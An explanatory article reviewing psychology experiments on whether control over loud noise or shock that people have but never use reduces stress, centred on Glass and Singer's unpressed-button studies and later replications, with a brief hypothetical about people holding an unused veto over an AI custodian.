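# Stress Relief from Control That Is Available but Never Used

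## What does it mean to have control and not use it?

People often bear something unpleasant better when they believe they could stop it. Psychologists have studied this since the late 1960s, mostly with loud noise and electric shock, and they claim that the belief can help even people who never act on it. A person has *potential control* when they believe that some response would change or end an unpleasant event but do not make that response.

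In a typical experiment, a person sits in a small sound-insulated room and works through arithmetic problems and comparisons of numbers and cubes, with a new slide every ten seconds. Once a minute, at an unpredictable moment, loudspeakers play a burst of noise at more than 100 decibels, made up of the overlapping sounds of voices in several languages, a ringing telephone and a typewriter. The 25 bursts last from 3 to 21 seconds each. The person has a button beside the chair. The experimenter has explained that pressing it would end the noise, that it would be preferable not to press it, and that the choice is entirely the person's own.

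Klein, Faraday and colleagues ran this version for *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating, Frustration, and Cardiovascular Responses* (2004), following a procedure published by the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer in 1972. The button worked, but none of the 20 people who knew about it pressed it. Another 21 people heard the same kind of noise with a button in the same place, but the experimenter never mentioned the button and none of them asked about it.

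Both groups heard the same noise, so any difference between them must come from what they believed or from chance, which is hard to rule out with groups of this size. But the people who knew about the button also knew that the experimenter hoped they would not use it, so they had in a sense agreed to the noise.

### Working controls, dummy controls and beliefs about them

Potential control is easy to confuse with three related concepts. *Exercised control* is control that a person uses during the event. *Perceived control* is the belief that one's own action could change the event, whether or not it could. *Objective control* is a real causal link between the person's action and the event, whatever the person believes. Someone who doesn't know that the button beside them can change the event has objective control but no perceived control.

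Objective control has a standard formal definition, which comes from Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*. It compares two probabilities: that an outcome occurs given that the person makes some response, and that it occurs given that the person does not. The person has control over the outcome if and only if

p(outcome | response) ≠ p(outcome | no response).

An outcome is uncontrollable when its probability is the same for every response the person could make. Suppose the outcome is five minutes of silence in the middle of the session. With a working button, the probability is 1 if the person presses it and 0 if they don't, since another burst is due within a minute or two. If the button is disconnected, the probability is 0 whether or not they press, so the button gives them no control over the outcome.

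Under this definition, a person has control as long as the button works, even if they never press it. But someone who never presses it observes only the right-hand side of the inequality, which is what happens without a press. Their beliefs about the left-hand side come entirely from the experimenter. A dog has to push a panel to find out what it does, whereas a person can be told, and this is mostly why potential control can be studied at all.

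When people take someone's word that they have control, they may have only a *dummy control*, which is a button, dial or right that they believe works but that does nothing. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) gave 130 healthy young adults repeated electric shocks and bursts of white noise. They told all of them that pressing the correct arrow key when a shape appeared on the screen would end the stimulation. This was true for 50 people, while the other 80 had dummy controls.

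A control can therefore be working or dummy, and a person can use it or leave it alone.

| | Used | Unused |
|---|---|---|
| **Working** | The arrow keys of the 50 people in Meier and colleagues who could end the shocks | The noise button in Klein and colleagues |
| **Dummy** | The arrow keys of the 80 people who pressed to no effect | The same noise button with its wire cut (a hypothetical case) |

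People in the right-hand column cannot tell which row they are in. As long as nobody presses it, a button that works gives exactly the same experience as one that doesn't. If the relief comes entirely from believing one has control, both buttons should also give exactly the same relief.

One might expect people in the left-hand column to find out quickly. Many did not. Meier and colleagues asked for a rating of perceived control after every nine trials, five times in all, and sorted people by the course their ratings took. Of the 80 with dummy keys, 38 landed in the groups whose sense of control was middling or rising. Of the 50 with working keys, 8 landed in the group whose sense of control stayed low. That low group reported more helplessness than the others, and the difference held after the researchers allowed for whether the keys had really worked. (The low group also received slightly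 more stimulation, by less than half a second a trial, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

We cannot infer whether people believe they have control from whether they actually have it, even when they are free to test their control. *Sense of control buffers against stress*, a recent article in *eLife*, repeats the old observation that objective control can matter to people only if they recognise that they have it.

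### Control without its usual companions

A person who can end a shock usually receives less shock. If that person then feels better than someone who could not end it, the reason might be the control or just receiving less shock. To rule out the second explanation, experimenters use a *yoked design*, in which a person without control receives exactly the same stimulation as a person with control. In *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, a brain-imaging study from 2021, some people could cut shocks short by rapidly pressing a button to turn a wheel on a screen. Each was paired with someone who received shocks of the same length while a wheel turned by itself.

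In the classic experiment, eight dogs held in hammocks learned to turn off a shock by pressing a panel with the nose. Eight more received shocks of the same number, length and pattern, but their panel did nothing, and a further eight received no shocks. A day later, the experimenters put all the dogs in a box where jumping a barrier ended the shock. The dogs that had controlled the shock and those that had received none jumped readily, but six of the eight whose panel had done nothing failed to escape. Maier and Seligman call this *learned helplessness*, a loss of effort and learning after events that one's actions could not affect. Over several years of such experiments, about two thirds of some 150 dogs showed it, and the rest behaved normally.

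People do something similar. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) describe an earlier experiment by Hiroto in which people exposed to inescapable noise later tended to sit through noise they could have escaped.

This resembles the scene with the button, because in both cases the person has a working way out and does not take it. An observer who recorded only behaviour could not tell potential control from helplessness, since the difference lies in what the person believes about the way out. How often people use an option is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of whether it does them any good.

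If nobody presses the button, both groups hear the same programme of noise, so yoking is unnecessary. An unused button also helps separate control from *predictability*, which is knowing when or how an unpleasant event will come. Yoking doesn't separate the two. A light that dims ten seconds before a shock makes the shock predictable but gives no power over it. Exercised control nearly always brings some predictability, since a person who ends a noise knows when it will end. A person who leaves the button alone learns nothing about when the next burst will start.

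In a review of the evidence, *Controllability and Human Stress* (1979), the psychologist Suzanne Miller concluded that people with control were less aroused than people without it, even when both groups could predict the event equally well. She added that "potential (but unexercised) control" seemed to have the same effect. To explain this, she proposed the minimax hypothesis, that control calms people because it guarantees a limit on how bad things can get. She worded the finding on potential control cautiously and noted weak methods and gaps in the studies she reviewed.

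The effect of control also has to be separated from the effect of success, because people who use a control well get what they want, which is pleasant. In *Sense of control buffers against stress*, participants had to stop a spinning wheel at the right moment, and those who felt more in control reported less stress. The association held after the researchers adjusted for how hard the task felt and how often people won, but the journal's reviewers still objected that the design confounded control with the rate of reward. The objection does not apply to the noise experiment, because nobody wins anything by leaving a button unpressed.

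### How researchers measure stress

So far "less stress" has covered several different measures. The simplest is people's own rating of how tense, anxious or helpless they feel. Skin conductance measures small changes in sweating, which increases with arousal. Researchers also record heart rate and blood pressure, and they may measure cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress. Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976), in *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels*, found that rhesus monkeys with control over loud noise had cortisol levels no different from those of monkeys that heard no noise. Levels were higher in monkeys that had no control and in monkeys that had it and then lost it.

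Persistence is a behavioural measure that researchers usually take after the stressor has stopped. It detects *aftereffects*, which are losses of persistence or accuracy that appear once the noise is over. For example, someone who coped well with the noise may give up early on a puzzle afterwards. In Klein and colleagues' version, people received two line diagrams 13 minutes after the last burst of noise and had to trace every line without lifting the pen or retracing any. One diagram was impossible, which the participants did not know. They had 20 copies of each diagram and 40 seconds per copy, and could stop trying whenever they liked. Researchers interpret longer persistence on the impossible diagram as a sign of more remaining tolerance for frustration.

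These measures often disagree. Klein and colleagues found no difference between groups in blood pressure or in performance on the problems during the noise. After it stopped, people who had known about the button had lower blood pressure and heart rate than those who had not. Women who had not known about the button were also more frustrated than women who had, but men showed no such difference. Measurements taken only during the noise would have shown no effect of the button.

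In *The effects of actual and potential stressor control*, Carr (1985) ran two experiments with bursts of loud noise, one on control that people used and one on control that they had but did not use. In both, the comparison group got the same noise and the same information about when it would come. People with control showed less bodily stress while they waited for a burst, but Carr found no reliable difference on the remaining measures, including self-reported stress and bodily responses to the noise itself. Self-reported stress during the wait was instead lower among people who habitually turned their attention away from the threat.

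Ratings of different feelings can also give different results. In the experiment by Meier and colleagues, people with working keys felt much less helpless than people with dummy keys, but anxiety and low mood rose by about the same amount in both groups. On a general measure of negative feeling, only women did better with working keys.

Weinstein, Quigley and Mordkoff (2002) observe in *Influence of control and physical effort on cardiovascular reactivity* that many studies compare people who must act to exert control with people who have little or no control, and that most of these find a stronger cardiovascular response in the people with control. This response may come from the effort of acting rather than from stress, because effort makes the heart work harder whether or not a person is distressed. Potential control requires no action, so cardiovascular results from studies of exercised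 control are a poor guide to its effects.

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure stress at different times. According to the summary in *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events*, a 2012 study of people afraid of spiders, a feeling of control lowers arousal and anxiety before shocks or loud tones and improves later work on puzzles and proofreading. An experiment may find one of these benefits without the other. Timing does not explain all of the disagreement, however, and a study that takes many measures but finds relief on only one supports a narrower conclusion than its title may suggest.

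### What kind of control is an unpressed button?

In 1973 the psychologist James Averill divided control into three kinds, a scheme he looked back on in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983). Behavioural control is direct action on the environment. Cognitive control is reducing uncertainty about an event or giving it a meaning. Decisional control is having a choice among courses of action. In *Coping with stress*, Shanahan and Neufeld (2010) define decisional control more exactly as positioning oneself within a stressful situation to make harm as unlikely as possible.

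The noise button gives behavioural control only if someone presses it. A person who leaves it unpressed does not act on the environment, but still has decisional control, because they can choose between enduring the noise and ending it, and cognitive control, because they know the noise need not go on. Shanahan and Neufeld's stricter sense of decisional control, which involves choosing the option with the least noise, fits less well because people who leave the button alone choose the option with the most.

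The classification matters because findings about one kind of control do not automatically apply to another. Averill reports that the kinds are not interchangeable and that their effects do not simply add up, because one may strengthen, cancel or even reverse the effect of another. He also insists that each kind sometimes raises stress, sometimes lowers it and sometimes has no effect. Evidence that people benefit from turning off a noise therefore does not show that they benefit from potential control, which is only being able to turn it off.

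That evidence could matter a great deal for people living under an *AI custodian*, a hypothetical AI system that provides for them and makes the important decisions about their lives. If these people kept a *nominal veto*, a formal right to block its decisions that they never exercise, could it keep them well, as the unpressed button is supposed to? Would it matter whether the veto was effective (using it would block the decision) or empty (using it would not)?

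## What did the noise experiments with an unpressed button find?

The best-known evidence on unused control comes from Glass and Singer (1972), in *Urban stress*, a book that grew out of a programme of laboratory and field experiments. By the time they summarised it, the programme had run for five years and included about two dozen studies. City dwellers mostly get their work done despite noise, crowding, litter and traffic, and the two psychologists wanted to know whether coping with these conditions had harmful effects.

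They had put the idea into the title of an earlier paper with L. N. Friedman, *Psychic Cost of Adaptation to an Environmental Stressor* (1969). If getting used to noise uses something up, people who have got used to it should be worse off after it stops. Testing this meant measuring people both during the noise and after it. The button had very different effects at these two times, and most misunderstandings of the experiment come from confusing these effects.

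### The tape and the switch

Glass and Singer made the noise by layering several sounds on a tape: two people speaking Spanish, one person speaking Armenian, a mimeograph (an office duplicating machine), a desk calculator and a typewriter. Listeners could not pick out any single sound. The mixture covered a wide range of frequencies, from about 500 to 7,000 cycles a second, which made it a fair stand-in for city noise.

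The loud version played at 108 decibels and the soft version at 56. Each increase of ten decibels means ten times the power, so the loud version had about 160,000 times the power of the soft one. The soft version was about as loud as people talking in the same room.

The noise came in bursts over a 24-minute session. To make it predictable, the experimenters spaced the bursts evenly or gave a signal before each one. Otherwise, people could not tell when the next burst would start. Klein and colleagues copied this schedule. Their bursts averaged nine seconds and filled no more than about five minutes of a 25-minute session, so even people who heard the loud tape spent most of their time in silence.

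*The Importance of Perceived Control* (Perlmuter and Monty, 1978) describes an experiment in which one group could end a noise by pressing a button. The experimenters encouraged them not to press it, saying they were measuring how the body adapts to noise. A second group had no button. Nobody in the first group pressed theirs, so both groups heard the same noise.

The request not to press kept the experiment valid, since anyone who pressed would have heard less noise than the other group. It also gave people a reason to sit through the noise, since doing so helped with a measurement. So here too the people with a button had in a sense agreed to the noise, and Gardner later tested whether such consent played a part.

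A smaller weakness is that the comparison group had no button. The button itself may reassure people or make them wonder what it is for. Klein and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a button beside everyone's chair. They kept the request not to press it, and it is hard to see how an experimenter could do without that request. If people felt free to press the button, some would, and the experiment would become a study of control that people use.

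### During the noise, people adapted with or without a button

The programme's most reliable result was that people got used to the noise. After the first few bursts, they did about as well on most tasks as people working in quiet. Glass and Singer tried clerical and spatial reasoning tests, a task that involved matching patterns with movements, and a driving simulator. The tasks ranged from very boring to quite interesting, but this made little difference.

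In one two-part test, people had to compare numbers, and the experimenters counted the errors in each part.

| | People | Errors in part 1 | Change | Errors in part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud noise | 18 | 3.28 | −1.85 | 1.43 |
| Soft noise | 20 | 3.30 | −1.48 | 1.82 |
| No noise | 10 | 2.80 | −0.20 | 2.60 |

In the first part, people who heard noise made about half an error more than people who worked in quiet. In the second part, they made fewer errors than the quiet group. The quiet group had only ten people, so this is no reason to think that noise makes people better at comparing numbers, but it is also hard to find any harm. The loud and soft groups were equally accurate at the start, when the extra 52 decibels should have mattered most, so the added volume had no visible effect on accuracy then.

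The body's reactions to the noise also shrank as the session went on. At first, each burst caused a jump in skin conductance, some tension in the neck muscles and a narrowing of the blood vessels in the finger. Loud noise initially caused a larger jump in skin conductance than soft noise, so that reaction could shrink by more. The reactions shrank at about the same rate whether or not people could predict the bursts.

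According to Perlmuter and Monty, people with a button and people without one showed the same physiological adaptation to the noise. The experiment therefore gives no support to the idea that having a button kept people calmer during the noise. A button could still have a calming effect, but it would have to show up in the first few minutes, because there is very little left to relieve once people have stopped reacting to the bursts.

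People adapted to noise on tasks that left them some attention to spare. When a person is already struggling with two tasks at once, noise causes more mistakes, mainly on the less important task. It also disrupts work that needs constant watching, such as monitoring a row of dials or keeping a pointer on a moving target. Having a mute button might therefore help an air traffic controller during the noise, even if it would not help a student comparing numbers.

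### Afterwards, the groups came apart

After the noise ended, the experimenters gave people line-tracing puzzles like those that Klein and colleagues later used, some of them secretly impossible. Every attempt at an impossible puzzle fails, so the number of attempts shows how many failures a person will accept before giving up, which is what Glass and Singer meant by tolerance for frustration. The number of attempts at a solvable puzzle would be harder to interpret, because someone who stopped after two might have either solved it or lost patience.

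The measure works only if people believe they might succeed. Someone who suspects a trick and moves on is showing good judgement but would still score as easily frustrated. Including soluble puzzles in the set helps, because a person who has just solved one has some reason to expect to solve the next. The number of copies also limits how long anyone can keep trying. In Klein and colleagues' version, with 20 copies and 40 seconds for each, even the most persistent person would stop after 13 minutes and 20 seconds.

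The number of attempts people make at an impossible puzzle is an odd measure of harm, because it isn't obvious that they are worse off for spending less time on it. The second task, proofreading, is important because someone who misses errors in a text has plainly done worse. Glass and Singer also used a task in which two responses compete, as when someone must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Exposure to noise made people do worse afterwards on all three tasks.

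How much worse people did after the noise depended less on its loudness than on whether they knew when the next burst was coming. People who had heard loud (108-decibel), unpredictable bursts made fewer attempts at the impossible puzzles than people who had heard equally loud, predictable ones. Even people who had heard soft (56-decibel), unpredictable bursts gave up sooner than those who had heard the loud, predictable ones.

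People who could have ended the noise by pressing a button made more attempts at the puzzles and did better at proofreading than people who could not. Glass and Singer reported that the group with the button showed minimal aftereffects compared with the group without one, although nobody had pressed it. They attributed the difference to helplessness, since people without a button could neither stop the noise nor predict it.

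Beliefs mattered more than volume over 24 minutes, but that may not hold over several years of childhood. In New York, Glass, Singer and S. Cohen studied children who lived in high-rise flats above traffic, where the noise ranged from about 75 decibels on the eighth floor to about 55 on the thirty-second. Children in noisier flats were worse at telling similar speech sounds apart, and the link was stronger among those who had lived there longer. The correlation was about 0.45, so noise levels accounted for about a fifth of the variation between children. The study could not rule out that other differences between families on high and low floors explained the link.

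### Was it the price of adapting?

The results cast doubt on the idea in the title of the 1969 paper, that the aftereffects came from adapting to the noise. If they did, people who adapted equally should have had equal aftereffects. But people with and without a button adapted to the same degree, and only those without it did badly afterwards. Likewise, people who heard predictable and unpredictable noise adapted equally, but only those who heard unpredictable noise did badly afterwards.

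By 1973, Glass and Singer had changed their minds, at least in part. They held that aftereffects come from accumulated exposure to something unpleasant, and that adapting to it does no damage. On this view, people can stop reacting to a noise and still show aftereffects.

This makes it hard to tell whether people are coping by observing them while the stress lasts. During the noise, the two groups did the same work equally well, and their skin and blood vessels were in the same state. They differed only after the noise had stopped, when they had something frustrating to do.

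### Versions of the switch

Glass and Singer then varied the control itself, in work with B. Reim in 1971 and in the book. In one variation, people came to believe that their responses could prevent the noise as well as end it. The aftereffects shrank here too. This variation is further from potential control, however, because people were using their control, even if it was an illusion. In another variation, a partner, rather than the participant, held the switch for ending the noise.

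The programme's broadest evidence was for the effect of predictability. Glass and Singer found that unpredictable noise did more damage than predictable noise across different schedules, loudness levels, laboratories and groups of people, including male and female students and middle-aged office workers. This range makes the aftereffect more credible, but the results on predictability do not show that the office workers, for example, would also benefit from a button they never press.

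Repeating an experiment in one's own laboratory will probably reveal whether the first result was a fluke, but it is less likely to reveal a flaw that every version shares. If the request not to press the button caused part of the effect, every version that includes the request will produce the same misleading result.

### How large is the effect?

Perlmuter and Monty describe the difference on the puzzles as significant, which means that chance alone would seldom have produced it. Significance doesn't measure how large the difference was, but the group sizes give some idea of what experiments like these can detect.

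Two groups differ significantly, by the usual standard of one chance in twenty, only if the gap between their averages is larger than about

t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations. Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups, t is a little over 2 for groups of this size, and the standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another.

To be statistically significant, the gap between two groups' averages must be at least 0.64 standard deviations with 20 people in each group, as in the larger groups in the table above, or 0.94 with ten in each. If the standard deviation on an impossible puzzle were about six attempts, then with ten people in each group, those with a button would have to average nearly six more attempts than the others for the difference to be significant.

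Effects of that size are uncommon in psychology. If the true benefit of a button were half a standard deviation, a worthwhile amount, an experiment with 20 people in each group would detect it only about one time in three. Those detections would overestimate the benefit, because only a difference of at least 0.64 standard deviations would be statistically significant. So even if the button does help, the earliest published results probably overstate how much. This problem is common in small experiments, and Glass and Singer's groups were a normal size for their time.

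The same calculation applies to the finding by Klein and colleagues that knowing about the button reduced frustration in women but not in men. The two groups of men had only nine and ten people, so a benefit would have had to reach 0.97 standard deviations to be significant. A sizable benefit for men could easily have gone undetected, so the study is weak evidence that men gain nothing from an unused button.

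Random assignment may also leave small groups unequal from the start. If a few unusually patient people land in the group with the button, that group will persist longer at the puzzles even if the button has no effect. Klein and colleagues checked for some of these differences and found that their groups reported similar stress in their lives and a similar general desire for control. The study also included 21 people who heard no noise.

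A quiet group like this is needed to test the common claim that the button removes the noise's aftereffects. Comparing people with and without a button can show only that the button reduces them. To show that it removes them, an experimenter must find that people with a button do as well as people who never heard the noise, and must test enough people in both groups to detect a difference. When Glass and Singer called the aftereffects minimal, they were comparing people with a switch to people without one.

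### The button did not abolish stress

During the noise, the two groups worked equally well and their bodies adapted equally. They differed later, in persistence and accuracy. People often retell the experiment as proof that a button nobody pressed took the stress out of the noise, but these findings support a much narrower claim.

A few years after their book, Glass and Singer, writing with Pennebaker in *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of Uncontrollable Environmental Events*, described the evidence for aftereffects as mostly poorer performance and said they gave physiology very little attention. They also described the aftereffects as relatively immediate. Working harder at a puzzle a few minutes after a noise has stopped is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how a person will feel the next day, let alone after a year next to a building site.

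Perlmuter and Monty make a larger claim than the noise experiment supports. They report the experiment accurately, including that both groups showed the same physiological adaptation. But they combine it with studies of rats that developed ulcers and of people who sweated less when they could choose the order of some tests, and conclude that a perceived absence of control is "destructive to the organism". The evidence about bodily stress in their article comes from these other studies, and the people who chose the order of their tests were using their control.

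Their own experiments were also about choosing. They asked people to learn twelve pairs of words, with 20 people in each group. Some people chose the second word of every pair, and others had to learn pairs that someone else had chosen. By the fourth attempt, those who had chosen remembered 8.90 pairs on average, and those who had not remembered 7.15. People who chose only the first three words averaged 7.95, which suggests that even a little choice can help. But everyone who benefited had made some choices, and learning word pairs is very different from sitting through loud noise.

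Perlmuter and Monty also write that the "mere illusion of control" improves performance. "Illusion" is a misleading word for the button, because an illusion is a false belief and Klein and colleagues used a button that worked. The people who thought they could end the noise were right, so their relief did not come from being deceived, even though no one used the button.

The early studies may have missed some benefit to the body. Klein and colleagues point out that the first experiments found no aftereffects in skin resistance or in the widening of blood vessels, and suggest that these measures may have been too insensitive. Their own results for blood pressure and heart rate after the noise fit this suggestion. They also left bowls of snacks within reach and weighed them before and after. Frustrated women ate more of the bland food than women who were not frustrated, but neither frustration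 nor the button affected how much men ate.

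## Did the noise result hold up?

In the psychologist Gerald Gardner's early experiments, people did worse after the noise, as they had for Glass and Singer. The effect disappeared in his later experiments, which he ran after US rules on research with human beings had come to apply to his work. The rules required informed consent, so he had to describe each experiment to people beforehand and let them decide whether to take part.

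Gardner published the series in 1978, along with a final experiment that varied only the consent procedure. Some people went through the new procedure before they heard the noise, and others heard it without the procedure, as everyone had a few years earlier. The aftereffects returned in the second group.

Gardner suggested that the rules on consent were the reason. They require researchers to tell people that they may stop taking part at any time without penalty. Someone who has heard this and stays has potential control, because they have a way to end the noise but do not use it. If Gardner was right, the consent procedure had the same effect as Glass and Singer's button.

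### Consent as an unused exit

This would support the original finding, because it would mean that a very different kind of unused exit also protected people. But it would also make the finding hard to test again. Everyone in a modern study has the right to leave, so even the comparison group has some control. An experiment with a button now compares people who have two ways out with people who have one, so the button should appear to help less than it did in 1972. Experimenters can't ethically restore the old comparison by telling people that they must stay.

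But consent also changes other things. People who consent to loud noise usually learn roughly what they will hear, how long it will last, and that it will not damage their hearing. This makes the noise more predictable, and Glass and Singer had found that predictable noise does less harm. People who hate noise can also go home before it starts, so those who remain may be harder to upset. And people may mind something less because they agreed to it. Gardner's final experiment cannot separate these explanations because the consent procedure introduces all these changes together. To separate them, an experimenter would have to describe the noise to some people without stressing their right to leave, and stress that right to others without describing the noise.

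Chance may also explain part of the change. If noise lowers persistence by half a standard deviation, two experiments with 20 people in each group would still both fail to detect it about 44% of the time. Gardner's final experiment is better evidence than his before-and-after comparison because it used both procedures over the same period, but it is only one experiment.

The 2004 experiment by Klein and colleagues also provides some direct evidence about what people believe after they consent. All participants gave informed consent. At the end, the researchers asked those who had heard noise but had not been told about the button whether they could have signalled the experimenter to turn the noise off. All of them believed they could not.

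So people can have the right to leave an experiment without feeling in control of the noise. This is not very surprising, since pressing a button is easy and private, whereas leaving means abandoning the session and explaining oneself to the experimenter. The women in this group also gave up on the impossible puzzle sooner than women who had sat in quiet, so consent did not prevent aftereffects in everyone.

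That counts against the strong version of Gardner's suggestion, that the right to leave is enough to remove the aftereffects. The right to leave may still help some people a little, but this weaker version fits almost any result. Whether or not the aftereffects appear, one can explain the result by how seriously people took their right to leave. To avoid this, researchers would need to ask people whether they felt free to leave, and then check whether those who did had smaller aftereffects.

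### More control, and different kinds of control

An early follow-up, *Effects of personal causation and perceived control* (Sherrod, Hage and colleagues, 1977), gave people control over when a noise started, when it ended, or both. The more control people had, the longer they persisted at a task afterwards. They also made fewer errors during the noise on a task that required attention to detail.

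The result for errors is surprising because Glass and Singer had found that people adapted equally well with and without a button. Klein and colleagues also found almost no difference during the noise. Out of 525 problems, men solved an average of 401 with a button and 395 without one, while women solved 428 with a button and 427 without one. Perhaps the task that Sherrod and colleagues used left people less attention to spare.

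A steady rise in persistence with each increase in control is more convincing than a single difference between two groups. But the experiment included control over starting the noise, and a person who starts a noise has used that control. It is therefore doubtful how much of the result applies to control that people leave unused. The result is better evidence that control helps in general.

The same is true of Koffman's master's thesis from the University of Manitoba, *Effects of Unpredictability and Uncontrollability in the Induction of Learned Helplessness*. Koffman wanted to separate control from predictability. People worked on a series of problems, and a loud noise sounded on half of the trials. For some people the noise was linked to how well they did, and for others it was unrelated. Half of each group received a signal before the noise. Of two more groups, one just listened to the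 noise and the other heard none.

People who had merely listened to the noise, or whose noise had been uncontrollable or unpredictable, did worse on a later task than people who had heard no noise. People who could control or predict the noise did no worse, and control made more difference than predictability. This supports the claim that noise leaves aftereffects and suggests that control prevents them, but people used this control, by solving problems, rather than just having it available.

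Koffman also describes a 1981 experiment by Lubow, Rosenblatt and Weiner, in which some people heard noise they could not escape but could make a response that had no effect on it. Having something to do prevented a drop in performance on a later, similar task. The researchers could not show the same benefit on Hebrew anagrams, a different kind of task, which they suspected were too easy for their Israeli participants. If the result is right, some of the benefit credited to control may come from being able to respond, even when the response has no effect.

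### Women, men and the quiet group

Klein and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment, and they also had a quiet group for comparison. When they analyzed men and women together, the three groups made about the same number of attempts at the impossible puzzle. The groups differed only when they analyzed men and women separately.

Among women, the results matched Glass and Singer's. Those with a button persisted about as long as those who had heard no noise, as we would expect if the button removed the aftereffect completely. But with only 11 women in each group, a difference between two groups had to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. A fairly large aftereffect could have remained undetected among the women with a button.

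Men who had heard noise, however, persisted longer than men who had sat in quiet, whether or not they knew about the button. Klein and colleagues suggest that the noise may have made men competitive, or that the puzzle gave them a welcome distraction. Because noise did not reduce men's persistence, there was no loss for the button to prevent, and it would be misleading to say that the button failed in men.

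It is also too early to say that the button works differently in men and women. The researchers found a significant benefit in one sex and not in the other, but this does not mean that the sexes differ significantly from each other. Their test for a sex difference covered all three groups, so its result also reflected men's odd response to the noise. If the button helped women by half a standard deviation more than it helped men, an experiment would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Klein and colleagues had 41 people in the two noise groups.

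After the noise, the differences in systolic blood pressure (p = 0.06) and heart rate (p = 0.09) between people who knew about the button and people who did not narrowly missed statistical significance. Oddly, people with the button had significantly lower readings than people who had heard *no noise at all*. Women's snacking followed a similar pattern, although the differences among the three groups were not significant. Women with a button ate 155 kilocalories on average, compared with 328 for women without one and 314 for women in quiet.

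If the button worked by removing the aftereffects of noise, it should have brought people back to the level of the quiet group, not below it. Klein and colleagues suggest that people in the quiet group, who could see the loudspeakers, may have kept expecting noise, or may have found undisturbed arithmetic so boring that it was stressful. It is also possible that people like hearing that a choice is entirely theirs, and that this relaxes them with or without noise. Nobody in the quiet group heard this, so the experiment did not test that explanation.

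Klein and colleagues suspected that persistence at the puzzle also partly reflected a lasting difference between people that was there before the noise. When they divided everyone into those who gave up early and those who kept going, the early quitters had already had higher heart rates during the session, at 75.7 beats a minute compared with 71.5.

### Airports, schools and offices

People in a laboratory know that the noise will stop within the hour, but children in a school under a flight path have no such assurance and cannot walk out of class. In *Physiological, motivational, and cognitive effects of aircraft noise on children*, Cohen, Evans and colleagues (1980) compared 142 children from the four noisiest elementary schools near Los Angeles International Airport with 120 from three quieter schools with similar pupils. A plane passed over the noisy schools about once every two and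 a half minutes. The loudest sounds in their classrooms averaged 74 decibels, compared with 56 in the quieter schools.

The researchers tested the children in a soundproofed trailer outside the school, so any effects they found had outlasted the noise. Children from the noisy schools had higher blood pressure, and were more likely to fail a cognitive task and to give up before their time ran out. The researchers had also expected the noise to change how the children paid attention, but mostly found that it didn't.

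The children were not randomly assigned to their schools. The groups differed in ethnic make-up and in how long the children had attended, and although the researchers adjusted for both, other differences may have remained. But giving up early in a quiet room is very close to what Glass and Singer saw in adults, and the children had lived with the noise for years. In *Chronic Noise and Psychological Stress* (1995), Evans, Hygge and Bullinger similarly found that children who lived with aircraft noise persisted less at hard tasks. Those children also had poorer long-term memory and higher levels of stress hormones.

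The noise may not need to be loud. According to EHS Today's *Low-level Noise Can Increase Health Risk, Lower Motivation* (2001), Gary Evans of Cornell University linked the mild noise of open-plan offices to more stress and lower motivation among experienced office workers. These workers also made less use of the control they had, adjusting their workstations less often than workers in quiet offices did.

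None of these studies gave participants a button. Outside the laboratory, the closest research on control is *Human response to environmental noise*, a survey of 1,015 people about aircraft noise. People who felt more control over the noise reported less of some of its effects but not of others. For the effects that were lower, feeling in control was a better predictor than the actual noise level.

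There are reasons to be cautious about treating this as strong support for the importance of perceived control. The comparison with noise level covers only the effects that were related to perceived control, which tilts it in favour of perceived control. The relationship could also run the other way, because people who sleep badly and feel wretched may conclude that nothing can be done about the planes. And people who feel in control of aircraft noise may be using that control, by shutting their windows or complaining to the airport. The survey therefore fits the laboratory findings but provides little evidence about options that people never use.

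### Two claims with unequal support

People often cite the noise experiments as evidence both that noise leaves aftereffects and that having a way to stop the noise reduces them, even if it is never used. The second claim depends on the first, but the first could be true even if the second is false.

| | Does noise leave aftereffects? | Does an unused way out reduce them? |
|---|---|---|
| Glass and Singer | Yes | Yes |
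| Gardner | Yes, without consent | Yes, if the right to leave is what helped |
| Sherrod and colleagues | – | Unclear, as people probably used some of their control |
| Koffman | Yes | Not tested, as people used their control |
| Klein and colleagues, women | Yes | Yes |
| Klein and colleagues, men | No, persistence rose | No difference |
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes, but without random assignment | Not tested |
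| *Chronic Noise and Psychological Stress* | Yes, but without random assignment | Not tested |

Literature reviews also support the first claim. Sheldon Cohen, who led the airport study, concluded in a 1980 review that a wide range of unpredictable and uncontrollable stressors, including electric shock and dealing with bureaucracy, leave aftereffects. People are often less sensitive to others afterwards too. *Motivational Consequences of Environmental Stress* (Evans and Stecker, 2004) describes studies in which short exposure to uncontrollable noise harmed later learning and performance. Some of these studies looked for helplessness during the noise, and others tested whether noise made people more vulnerable to helplessness from another source.

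Cohen found that a more demanding task can also produce aftereffects, even when people don't lack control. Some of what looks like helplessness after noise may therefore be tiredness from concentrating through it. He examined several theories, including helplessness and the effort of adapting, and concluded that aftereffects have many causes. If so, a button might prevent the aftereffects that come from feeling helpless but not those that come from hard work.

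On the second claim, Cohen found that giving people more control over a stressor or making it more predictable reduces aftereffects. But this finding combines control with predictability and is not specifically about control that people leave unused. Among the experiments in the table, the clearest independent evidence that an unpressed button helps is a comparison between 11 women who knew about the button and 11 who did not. Gardner's experiment adds support only if we accept his explanation of it.

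### What people thought the experimenter wanted

Small groups make results unreliable, but larger groups would not solve every problem. Martin Orne, who studied how people behave when they know they are in an experiment, argued that participants are never neutral towards it. They think about what is going on and treat it as a social occasion with its own rules.

This is a particular worry when an experimenter tells someone about a button and adds that she would prefer them not to press it. People who go along with this have done her a favour, and may go on being helpful by trying harder at the puzzles than people who never heard about the button. The result would look like relief from stress, even if both groups felt equally bad. This explanation fits the original results on puzzles and proofreading quite well, but it does not fit everything Klein and colleagues found. Men who knew about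 the button persisted no longer than other men who heard the noise, and it is hard to see how a wish to be helpful would lower anyone's blood pressure.

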